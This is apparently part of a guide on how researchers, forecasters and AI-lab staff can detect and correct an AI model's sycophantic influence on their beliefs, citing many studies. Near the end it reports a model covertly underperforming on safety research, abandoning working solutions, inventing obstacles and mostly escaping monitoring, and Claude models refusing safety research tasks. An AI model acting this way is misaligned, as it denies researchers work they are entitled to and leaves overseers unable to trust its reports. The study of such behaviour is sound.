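Ruth can use the same method. At the start of the month, she writes down credences for her question and for several similar ones that she won't discuss with the assistant, such as whether other safety techniques will hold up. At the end, she answers them all again without looking at her notes. If her credence in the technique rose by 48 points and the others rose by 8 on average, about 40 points of the rise are specific to her question. Those points may come from the assistant's influence, from anything else she learned about the technique, or both.

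One control question isn't enough, because Ruth's answer to it fluctuates too. If credences were as noisy as the Duke ratings, a credence would have to change by about 44 points out of 100 to rule out chance. Subtracting the change on one control question would raise that threshold to about 62 points, because it adds the noise in the control answers. Subtracting the average change on five control questions would raise it only to about 48, so Ruth's rise of almost 50 points would exceed the threshold with five controls but not with one. Credences about definite events are probably steadier than ratings of an idea's quality, but Ruth could still conclude very little from a shift of 10 points.

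### Asking without revealing a view

Ruth can write "How likely is this technique to work on next year's models?" instead of "I'm starting to think this technique will hold up." Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this change in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They turned 40 debatable questions into matching statements, sent both to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models grade the replies for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored about 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored near zero. Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

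Phrasing a request as a question doesn't help much if Ruth has already given her opinion. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing a job. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models.

Ruth can't rely on sounding unsure to hide her view, either. Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy when users sounded less certain, but Parikh found that models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" about 27 points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?". Part of this difference may arise because a model can agree that either name *might* be better.

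Even neutral questions can get different answers depending on their wording. Parikh's models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but only 31% of the time when the message named both options. For "Should I go with Luna?", the figure was 71%. Ruth can check for this by asking in one session how likely the technique is to work, and in another how likely it is to fail. If the answers are 75% and 50%, they add up to 125% instead of 100%, so the wording has affected at least one of them.

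Ruth should also watch for the word "we" in her prompts, which comes naturally after weeks of working with an assistant. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models with downloadable weights more than 42,000 factual questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer with "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, so Ruth can't avoid the problem by presenting her opinion as an expert's. Saying that she is an expert herself would make little difference.

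Neutral questions have a drawback, because an assistant can't correct a misunderstanding that the user hasn't revealed. Seo and colleagues also found that every model they tested became more accurate when the user suggested the right answer. Ruth can get both benefits by asking neutrally first and giving her reasons afterwards. She should use a fresh chat with memory switched off, since stored notes may also reveal her opinion.

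Even trained users reveal more than they intend. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write prompts. The training made the AI's advice copy users' mistaken rankings less often, but their errors still got into the advice.

### Two sessions with opposite views

To measure how much her opinion affects the assistant's answer, Ruth can open two fresh sessions and say in one that she thinks the technique will work and in the other that she thinks it will fail. The prompts should otherwise be identical, and both should ask for the probability that the technique will work. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines sycophancy by this kind of comparison, which tests whether the model would still agree if the user had taken the opposite view.

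A single session can be misleading, because an assistant that agrees with a researcher may favor that position whichever side the researcher takes. When Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told a small model, Llama-3-8B, that books are better than films, it agreed 90% of the time. It disagreed about as often when he said that films are better, so it was apparently biased toward books rather than sycophantic. On cats and dogs, however, it usually agreed with whichever side he took. Buchan tested only one model and told it to talk like a friend, so his results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of how Ruth's assistant will behave.

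If the assistant answers 85% when Ruth sounds hopeful and 35% when she sounds doubtful, her attitude is swaying its estimate, and its agreement over the past month was weak evidence. If it answers 72% and 68%, her attitude hardly affects it. She should run each version at least three times, because the same message can get different answers, and compare the arguments as well as the probabilities.

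*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes a variation in which the tester asks a neutral question, then asks it again while stating a preference for the opposite of the model's answer, without adding any argument. If the model changes sides, new evidence from the tester can't be the reason.

This test can't detect a fixed lean, and two short sessions don't reproduce a month of conversation. A good result is still a reason to discount less. In Ruth's earlier calculation, reducing the chance of slant from 60% to 30% raised the right credence from 71% to 80%.

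### The strongest opposing case

In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. People normally find more faults in the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. The researchers prevented this by asking participants to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not prevent it.

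Ruth can do this in a few minutes for each of her five arguments. If one relies on a test with only three models, she can ask whether she would have accepted such a small test as proof that the technique fails. This addresses careless judgment, which she can correct without new facts.

Later results for considering the opposite are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, seeing a high rating of a supplier's past performance raised participants' own ratings. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from about 74% to 68%, but made no clear difference to how they rated its service.

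The technique can also cause over-correction. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible reasons it works. People may split the difference between two explanations, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Either would help someone whose belief is too extreme, but would also pull a justified 95% confidence towards 50%. Ruth should therefore change her mind because of what the opposing case contains, not because she managed to think of one.

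A researcher can write the opposing case herself or ask a model for it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared similar options for people who had read about a study and then learned it was invented. Some had to write three arguments for the opposite conclusion, while others received three to think about. Receiving arguments helped people give up the unsupported belief, as did training about the tendency to hold on to such beliefs. The researcher doesn't have to come up with every objection herself, but writing a few first will show her whether the model has missed any.

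A researcher may need to ask a model specifically to look for objections. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested 11 models on a version of Wason's number game, in which they proposed sequences to discover a hidden rule. Like people, they tended to propose sequences that fitted their current guess. When instructed, for example, to consider counterexamples, they discovered 56% of the rules, up from 42%. Ruth could ask, "What result on a larger model would show that this technique fails, and has anyone looked for it?"

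A decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann offers some indirect support for seeking objections. Participants who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together when a larger share of the AI's arguments went against their leaning. This is only a correlation, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants to request those arguments.

An assistant will produce a case against the technique whether or not it works, and the conspiracy experiments showed how much a second conversation can change someone's beliefs. So Ruth should ask fresh sessions for the best case on each side, at the same length, and compare them. If the case against is just as strong, the assistant can probably argue well for a false conclusion on this question, and its five arguments deserve little weight. Her confidence has better support if the case against is clearly weaker despite a serious attempt.

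### Rebuilding the argument from primary sources

Ruth can also close the assistant and try to reach her conclusion from the published evidence. She lists the claims her five arguments depend on, finds the original papers and searches for other tests of the same claims. If she opened only the papers the assistant cited, she would catch invented results, but she would still be reading only the papers it selected.

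For example, suppose one of the assistant's arguments is that the technique worked on three larger models. She confirms this, searches the literature and finds nine such tests, of which five failed. Everything the assistant told her was true, but the full record supports a much weaker conclusion. If she finds instead that all nine succeeded, she should discount her belief less than she had planned.

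This is the most thorough check on the list, but it also takes the most work, and people don't readily do it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Ruth should probably start with the claim that would change her credence most if it failed.

She can't identify that claim from the assistant's tone. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while they used AI to explore literature and develop ideas. The AI's confident tone made it harder for them to see which parts of its output needed the most scrutiny, and they often struggled to work out where the content came from.

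### Waiting, and asking someone else

Most of the persuasion that experiments have measured fades within months, so Ruth might put the question aside for a few weeks, then answer it once from memory and again after reading her notes. If her credence has fallen from 99% to 60% and returns to 99% when she reads the notes, she had forgotten the arguments. If she reads the notes and wonders why the arguments impressed her, she was probably less careful the first time.

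Ruth's notes contain the same selected arguments, though, so she won't learn what the assistant left out by waiting. She also has to wait long enough for her memory of the conversation to fade, and she may need to decide about the second safeguard before then. Nobody seems to have tested waiting as a remedy for AI influence. Answers fluctuate anyway, so she should repeat her control questions at the same time.

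A colleague who hasn't discussed the technique with an AI can give Ruth a more independent opinion. She should give him the question and the list of published tests, and ask for his credence before telling him hers. If she starts with the five arguments, she passes on the assistant's selection of arguments. She can show him those afterwards and ask what is missing. If he moves from 55% to 80% after reading them, he found them persuasive without having spent a month with an assistant that agreed with him.

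Psychologists have often found that people give other people's advice less weight than it deserves because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's. Ruth has five detailed arguments in mind and may hear only a sentence or two from her colleague, so his 55% will probably seem less well founded than it is. But he may know less about the technique than she does, so she shouldn't simply adopt his number.

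### Warnings, disclosure and asking the model

Ruth could more easily remind herself that AI can be biased, but this may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such reminders on 2,610 people discussing a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been right or more willing to repair the relationship. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not a large one.

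Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), which reports three experiments on an invented medical task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Warnings about AI errors reduced how often people copied these mistakes and how much of the bias they carried into later decisions made without AI. But people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

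A participant who doubts the AI's verdict on a tissue sample can look at the colours again, but someone who doubts a sycophantic chatbot's account of a quarrel has nothing comparable to check. This may explain why warnings had less effect in the quarrel case. Ruth's question is more like the quarrel until she reads the papers and can check the AI's claims against them.

A warning can also make people reject good information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue truthfully against economic beliefs that conflict with the consensus of academic economists. Telling people beforehand that it was biased against their political party reduced its effect by 28%. People who were warned still listened, but they argued more. Among those who had strongly held the mistaken belief, the share who completely reversed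 their view fell from 34% to 22%.

People who know about a possible bias often don't know how large it is, and *Reactance to Transgressors* notes that they frequently over-correct as a result. A general awareness of bias would be more useful to Ruth if it led her to measure the slant in her own assistant.

Ruth could report her credence before and after the month, the claims she checked, and any choice that would have changed the result. Saying only that she used AI wouldn't help her readers much, because they wouldn't know which of her conclusions the assistant had changed.

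Turner suggests using a standing file to instruct a coding agent to state its choices openly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This seems sensible and takes only a few minutes to set up, but it still relies on the agent to recognise which choices matter.

Ruth could also ask the assistant whether it was biased, but its answer would be poor evidence either way. A sycophantic model may apologise because the question suggests that she wants an apology, and Seo and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?" made models abandon correct answers. The two-session test is better because it shows how the assistant responds to someone with the opposite view. Asking what the assistant left out is still useful, since Ruth can look up whatever it mentions.

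### Whether AI can teach better judgment

If an AI could teach people to judge claims well, Ruth might need fewer of these checks over time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study that looked for lasting improvement. In three sessions, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

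The AI raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. When they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the final session than in the first. The whole decline came from fake items, which they increasingly took to be real.

This is only weak evidence that the AI made people worse. Everyone in the study used it, so without a comparison group we can't tell whether they would have become bored or careless anyway. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. People may have been tired after the conversations or briefly dependent on the AI, and partly recovered between sessions. But there was no sign that they had learned a lasting skill.

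The way an AI teaches may matter. Participants tended to be better at spotting fakes without help if their AI asked guiding questions, and worse if it gave the answer at the start. But the researchers compared about twenty such strategies, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

Lessons about AI have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a course in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. An earlier study by Puppart and Aru found that a short course did not make students less reliant on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. So a month of reading good arguments may not have made Ruth a better judge of them. She could find out by occasionally assessing a paper alone before asking the assistant about it.

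### A procedure for Ruth

Ruth could do the following in about two days, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Write down today's credence, one line on each of the five arguments, and which findings would raise or lower her credence. Otherwise she may keep checking until something agrees with her.
2. With memory switched off, ask for a probability neutrally, and then run the two opposite sessions three times each. Use the results to revise her 60% guess that the assistant is slanted.
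3. Write down three ways the technique could fail. Then ask fresh sessions for the best case on each side and judge how much stronger one is than the other.
4. Choose the claim that supports most of her confidence, close the assistant, and look for every published test of it.
5. Ask a colleague who hasn't discussed the question with an AI for his credence, and only then show him the arguments.
6. Settle on a new credence, record it alongside five control questions, and set a date to answer them all again.

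She shouldn't lower her credence at every step, because several of these checks measure the same slant. The checks can also raise her credence. If the opposite sessions give nearly the same answer, most of the published tests succeeded, and her colleague says 85%, she should end up well above 71%. If she could test the technique on a larger model in the same two days, she should probably do that first, since the result would be new evidence about the technique itself.

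Suppose Ruth never wrote down the 50% she started with. Her memory is a poor substitute, because people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. She can look for evidence from before the month began, such as an email to a colleague, a draft plan or a budget that included the second safeguard. Her first messages to the assistant may also show how sure she was.

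If she finds nothing, she can try several starting points. Under the same assumptions about her assistant, someone who began at 30% should now be at about 51%, and someone who began at 70% at about 85%. She could narrow that range by finding out how many similar techniques kept working when larger models arrived. If she would build the second safeguard at both 51% and 85%, she doesn't need to know where she started.

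## When the belief is about AI: forecasters and lab staff

For a month, Ruth has been asking an AI model how well her technique, which is meant to make AI models safer, will work on that model's successors. Unlike a model asked about bridges or vaccines, this one is an example of what she studies as well as a source, and the company that built it would like her to think well of it.

This makes some of the evidence she gets from the assistant better than usual and some of it worse. If she wants to know whether current models can find mistakes in statistics papers, she can give the assistant ten papers with known mistakes and count how many mistakes it finds. She has no need to discount the result for coming from an AI, since she is asking what an AI can do. But if she asks the assistant how good it is at finding mistakes, or how safe it is, her only evidence is its own claim.

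### The model as a witness about itself

Suppose Ruth asks her AI assistant whether it would ever deceive her, and it says no. Developers train models towards answers that people approve of, so a deceptive model would probably say no as well. If 99% of honest models and 95% of deceptive ones would give that answer, the likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04. If Ruth was 50% confident that the model was honest before she asked, she should now be about 51% confident. The 99% and 95% are invented, but realistic figures would probably also be close together.

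Ruth should learn more from an admission of deceit, because on these numbers 5% of deceptive models would make one, compared with only 1% of honest models. But models also play along with the story a user seems to be telling. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, recounts a test in which Claude managed an inbox where every email described terrible wrongdoing. Claude sent the evidence to an obviously invented address for an investigative reporter. Bowman thought the model knew better than that, and took this as a sign that it was role-playing. If Ruth writes as if she expects a confession, an honest model might give one.

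Statements about a model's inner life are even harder to use as evidence. Kyle Fish ran many open-ended conversations between copies of Claude and tried not to steer them. Nearly all of the conversations turned to consciousness, then to gratitude, and then to something like religious bliss. Bowman's best guess is that training taught the model to take conversations in a warm and curious direction and that the copies amplified this habit in each other, but neither researcher is sure of the cause. If one of Ruth's long chats ended the same way, this habit could explain the assistant's account of its feelings whether or not it has any. A flat denial would be no more informative, because a developer could train a model to give one.

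Models also learn about AI from what people have written about it. Bowman thinks descriptions of Claude behaving badly help cause such behaviour. An assistant's gloomy or cheerful view of AI may therefore partly repeat articles Ruth has already read, and if she treats it as new evidence, she would be counting them twice.

A model maker's interest in what people believe about AI is a separate reason for caution. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes its new model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, and tells customers that they can delegate to it with more confidence and trust its judgement. This may be true, but OpenAI would probably have written something similar if it were not. A company may also have competing interests, since it gains when customers think its model is safe and when investors think AI will soon transform the economy. None of this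 shows that any company has trained a model to favour its interests, but Ruth can't assume that a model's errors about AI are random. She could ask a different company's model about her assistant, which would help if the bias comes from rivalry between companies but not if it comes from an interest they share.

### Whether using AI changes what experts think of it

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* reports one of the few experiments that bear directly on this. Starting in March 2026, Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and compared them with 560 others who were not offered it. None of the 960 had been using coding agents regularly.

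After the free months ended, 31% of the first group paid for a subscription themselves, compared with 14% of the second. Six months after the start, 46% of the first group and 27% of the second used a coding agent regularly, according to the Korean news report *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026). Using the tool for a period made experts more willing to pay for it, which suggests that use raised their opinion of it.

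It is less clear whether the higher opinion was correct. Among those given access, 55% said that coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. The group with access reported starting 14% more projects than the comparison group. They submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, with a margin of error from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, and an automated grader found no clear difference in quality. Six months is short for academic publishing, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers.

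The trial's main results concern work, but the researchers also surveyed people's views of AI's wider implications. Using the agent could change those views in two ways. A social scientist who watches an agent clean a dataset in four minutes learns something about agents. She may also chat with it about the future of her profession and come to agree with what it says. Only the second would be a reason for the kind of discount Ruth is considering, and randomizing access to the tool can't separate the two. A better experiment would let everyone use the agent but vary what it says about AI.

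MIT Sloan paid for the trial, and Anthropic supplied the accounts. One of the three researchers works for Anthropic, and another took a paid post there during the study. They published a result that is unlikely to help Anthropic's sales, which is mildly reassuring.

There is no direct evidence about the people most affected. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI safety researchers, forecasters or lab staff to use a model heavily or lightly and then compared their credences about AI.

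Surveys show that heavy users think more highly of AI, but not why, because optimists are more likely to sign up in the first place. In the survey that preceded the Claude Code trial, users of coding agents were more optimistic than other social scientists, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. Liao and colleagues found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed on a ChatGPT plan expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The Claude Code trial shows that comparing users with non-users can mislead. Researchers who had adopted agents before the trial began produced 27% more papers than the comparison group, but randomly assigned access did not reproduce that advantage within six months.

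Some scholars openly base their view of AI on their own use of it. Brookings' *The train has left the station* agrees with a colleague who wrote that agents are coming for the social sciences "like a freight train", and supports this by listing what its authors had done with coding agents in the previous month. This kind of argument is sensible because they saw the agents do the work, but the list includes only successes, and the work may have taken longer than they thought.

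### Feeling faster

METR tested whether people can tell how much AI speeds them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

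The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial is out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. In METR's follow-up, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect, but the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Researchers who still cite the 19% slowdown as a reason to doubt a colleague's experience with current tools are over-correcting.

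The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times still matters, because people continue to rely on such impressions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic staff say a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The staff may be right, since they have better tools and more practice. But a forecaster who uses their answers to predict how fast AI research will go should also look for data from timed tasks.

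Confidence in one's own checks may be no more reliable. In the accounts of AI-assisted programming that Eisty analysed, researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the code was associated with how much they trusted the tool and themselves, but not with how they had evaluated the code.

### Advice about safety research

Ruth also asks her assistant which of two experiments to run, or whether a rival approach looks promising. A model can be excellent at one subject and poor at another, so how much weight she gives its advice should depend on the subject. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but models do much worse at judging research plans in Ruth's field.

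Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, all written by a model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their judgments. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

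These figures can be converted into likelihood ratios. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that experienced researchers would prefer her first experiment to her second. If a model that agrees with them 60% of the time also picks the first, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and she should move to 78%. If a researcher who agrees with them 77% of the time picks the first, she should move to 89%. If the model's agreement with them is no better than chance, she should stay at 70%, however well it explains its choice.

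She shouldn't do the opposite of what a below-chance model recommends, because with only 92 pairs each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The test also doesn't show that any colleague's opinion is worth much more than the model's, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgments as the researchers did. One of the researchers behind the test accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The test also measures only agreement, and the proposal the researchers preferred might have turned out to be a waste of time.

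An AI model can help poorly with safety research for reasons other than lack of ability. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as research on making models more capable, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

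This affects what Ruth can learn from a failure. Suppose she is 50% sure that an approach is sound and asks an agent to make it work. If the approach is unsound, the agent will certainly fail. If it is sound, an agent that tries hard will fail 20% of the time, and one that quietly holds back will fail 50% of the time. After a failure, her credence in the approach should be

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17% if the agent tried hard, and

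0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33% if it held back.

If she wrongly assumes the model made a full effort, she may drop a good idea. An open refusal would mislead her less, because she would know she had learned nothing about the approach. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe an earlier test of four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models often refused to do the research.

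Ruth could check her agent's effort by describing the same coding task as safety research in one session and as ordinary engineering in another. If the agent does much better in the second session, she should treat its earlier failures as weak evidence.

### Ten forecasters who ask the same model

Forecasters' standard protection against one person's mistakes is to average many people's predictions. Averaging works less well if those people all make the same mistake.

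Suppose n people each forecast the score that next year's best model will get on some test. Assume that their errors have the same variance, s², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. At r = 0, one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. The error in the group's average then has a variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m forecasts would have an error variance of s² ÷ m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

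m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters are worth | A hundred forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even a million forecasters provide no more information than two independent ones, because adding people can't cancel an error they all share. An organiser with ten such forecasters would gain almost nothing by recruiting ninety more. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would roughly double the information the original ten provide.

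Consulting the same model could raise r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, but it could also make each forecaster more accurate. Suppose ten people working unaided have an r of 0.2 and each has an error variance of s². The variance of their average forecast's error is then 0.28s². If AI raises r to 0.5, the group's variance becomes 0.55 times each person's new variance. AI would have to cut individual variance by about half for the group to do as well as before. If AI cut it by only a quarter, each forecaster would be more accurate, but the average of their forecasts would be less accurate.

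*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on AI help, found the gain in accuracy without a consistent sign of this drawback. In the experiment, 991 people answered forecasting questions with help from a chatbot. Some used a version of GPT-4 that followed the advice of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, while others used a version told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both versions made people about a quarter more accurate than a weaker model did. Without one unusual question that strongly affected the comparison, the first version improved accuracy by roughly 40% and the second by under 30%.

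Oddly, even a deliberately bad adviser helped. Perhaps it supplied useful facts along with its bad judgment, or just made people think for longer. The researchers did not consistently find that AI harmed the crowd's combined forecast by making predictions more alike. But participants had access to the model for only a few questions, and predictions may become more alike among forecasters who talk to the same assistant every day.

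Using several different models reduces the correlation between people's errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one collection of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A team split among Claude, GPT and Gemini should still have somewhat less correlated errors than one that uses only Claude.

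A more promising practice is to collect everyone's forecast before anyone consults a model, and to keep it alongside the forecast they make afterwards. The group can then combine the human and machine forecasts. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found that models' forecasts improved by 17% to 28% when the models were given the typical human forecast, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. An organiser can also check whether people's forecasts moved closer together after they used AI and, once the outcomes are known, whether the change made the average more accurate.

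Of these practices, only scoring forecasts against outcomes can show a forecaster that the model was right. If her aided forecasts beat her unaided ones over fifty questions, discounting the model's help to protect her independence would make her forecasts less accurate. But the forecasts people most want, such as whether AI will outperform all human researchers by 2035, take years to resolve. In the meantime, she can score herself on test results and release dates, but a model that helps with those may still be biased on the larger question.

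Forecasters shared errors about AI before chatbots could have caused them. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, held before ChatGPT came out, superforecasters on average gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Keeping AI away from forecasters would not have prevented this mistake, and a group that had discussed the question with a model that gave accurate information might have made a smaller one.

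### What shapes a lab employee's view

Suppose Ruth's old classmate Daniel works for the company that makes her assistant, uses its models all day, and is 90% sure that AI will make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Most of his colleagues agree. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected such a discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

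The model may have persuaded Daniel, but his view has several other possible causes. He may own shares that will be worth a lot if he is right. He eats lunch with people who think the same. He probably took the job because he already expected AI to advance quickly, and he may have used models that the public hasn't seen. Only his experience with those models would be evidence about AI. If they are impressive enough, his 90% may be correct, and discounting it because he talks to a model all day would discard some of the best information anyone has.

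These causes also push beliefs in different directions depending on the question. Someone who owns shares in an AI company would like to believe that AI will be powerful and that the company's own model is safe. So Daniel's pay is a reason to discount his confidence in his employer's safety tests, but it gives little reason to discount his worries about them.

To separate the model's influence from the other causes, someone could compare Daniel with people who share only some of them, such as a finance colleague who has the same shares and goes to the same lunches but hardly uses the model for thinking, or a university researcher who uses it all day but owns no shares. If heavy and light users on the staff hold the same views about 2030, conversations with the model are probably not the main cause. Daniel's forecasts from before he joined would show how much his views have changed.

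Such comparisons can show that an obvious explanation is wrong. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 programmers before and after their projects adopted AI agents. Their reviews of each other's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 programmers on projects without agents. A company that looked only at its own staff would have wrongly concluded that AI had made them lazy.

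Private information is the hardest to assess from outside. When Daniel tells Ruth that she would agree with him if she knew what he knows, she can't check, but she can ask him for dated predictions about what the public will see when his company releases its next model, and score them later. Daniel also has to be careful not to dismiss people who lack his information. Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that officials with access to secrets stop learning from anyone without it. Private information may also reach an employee through a model. If an agent summarised the test results Daniel has in mind, it also selected which ones to leave out.

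### What an organisation can do

Before Daniel's company releases a model, its staff have to judge whether the model is safe. They may have used the company's current model to design the tests, analyse the results and draft the report. Any bias in the current model could affect all three stages, as well as the staff's own opinions. Individual checks help, but an organisation can also take precautions that one person can't.

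A lab can keep a log of which judgments a model shaped. For each important choice, such as what counts as a failed test, the log would show who suggested the options, what the model recommended, and whether anyone had a view before the model gave one. It should also include the reasons the model gave at the time. The log has to be drawn from the conversations, since people don't reliably remember how a model influenced them. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, gave agents the test that their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. The agents scored 77% to 81%, but their reasons for analytical decisions were unclear. A log can help a reviewer find the choices to examine, but it can't show that the model changed anyone's mind, because the person might have made the same choice alone.

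The company could check that with a coin-flip audit, which would repeat on its own staff the trial that Herdağdelen and colleagues ran on outside analysts, with chance deciding which option the agent favours. With 100 decisions, and the agent favouring each option in 50 of them, the margin of error on its influence would be about 20 percentage points. The audit would clearly detect an effect as large as the one in the trial, but would miss an influence of 10 points.

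The company would have to warn staff that such audits happen, reveal each one soon afterwards, and keep the audits away from decisions where a wrong choice could hurt someone. The warning might make staff more careful than usual, and the audit would then understate the agent's ordinary influence. Auditors should also compare what people write as well as what they decide. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two coding agents each analyse the same survey data on immigration and support for social policy 20 times. Telling the agents what a researcher expected to find changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, and it biased how they described the results.

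Another option is to give the decision to a reviewer who hasn't used the model to think about it. The reviewer needs the raw results, because a summary by the same model would reintroduce its lean. Ideally, some reviewers would not have discussed the general question with the model either, though such people are becoming rare in AI companies. Someone who uses a rival's model is a reasonable second choice, but less independent because different models often share errors.

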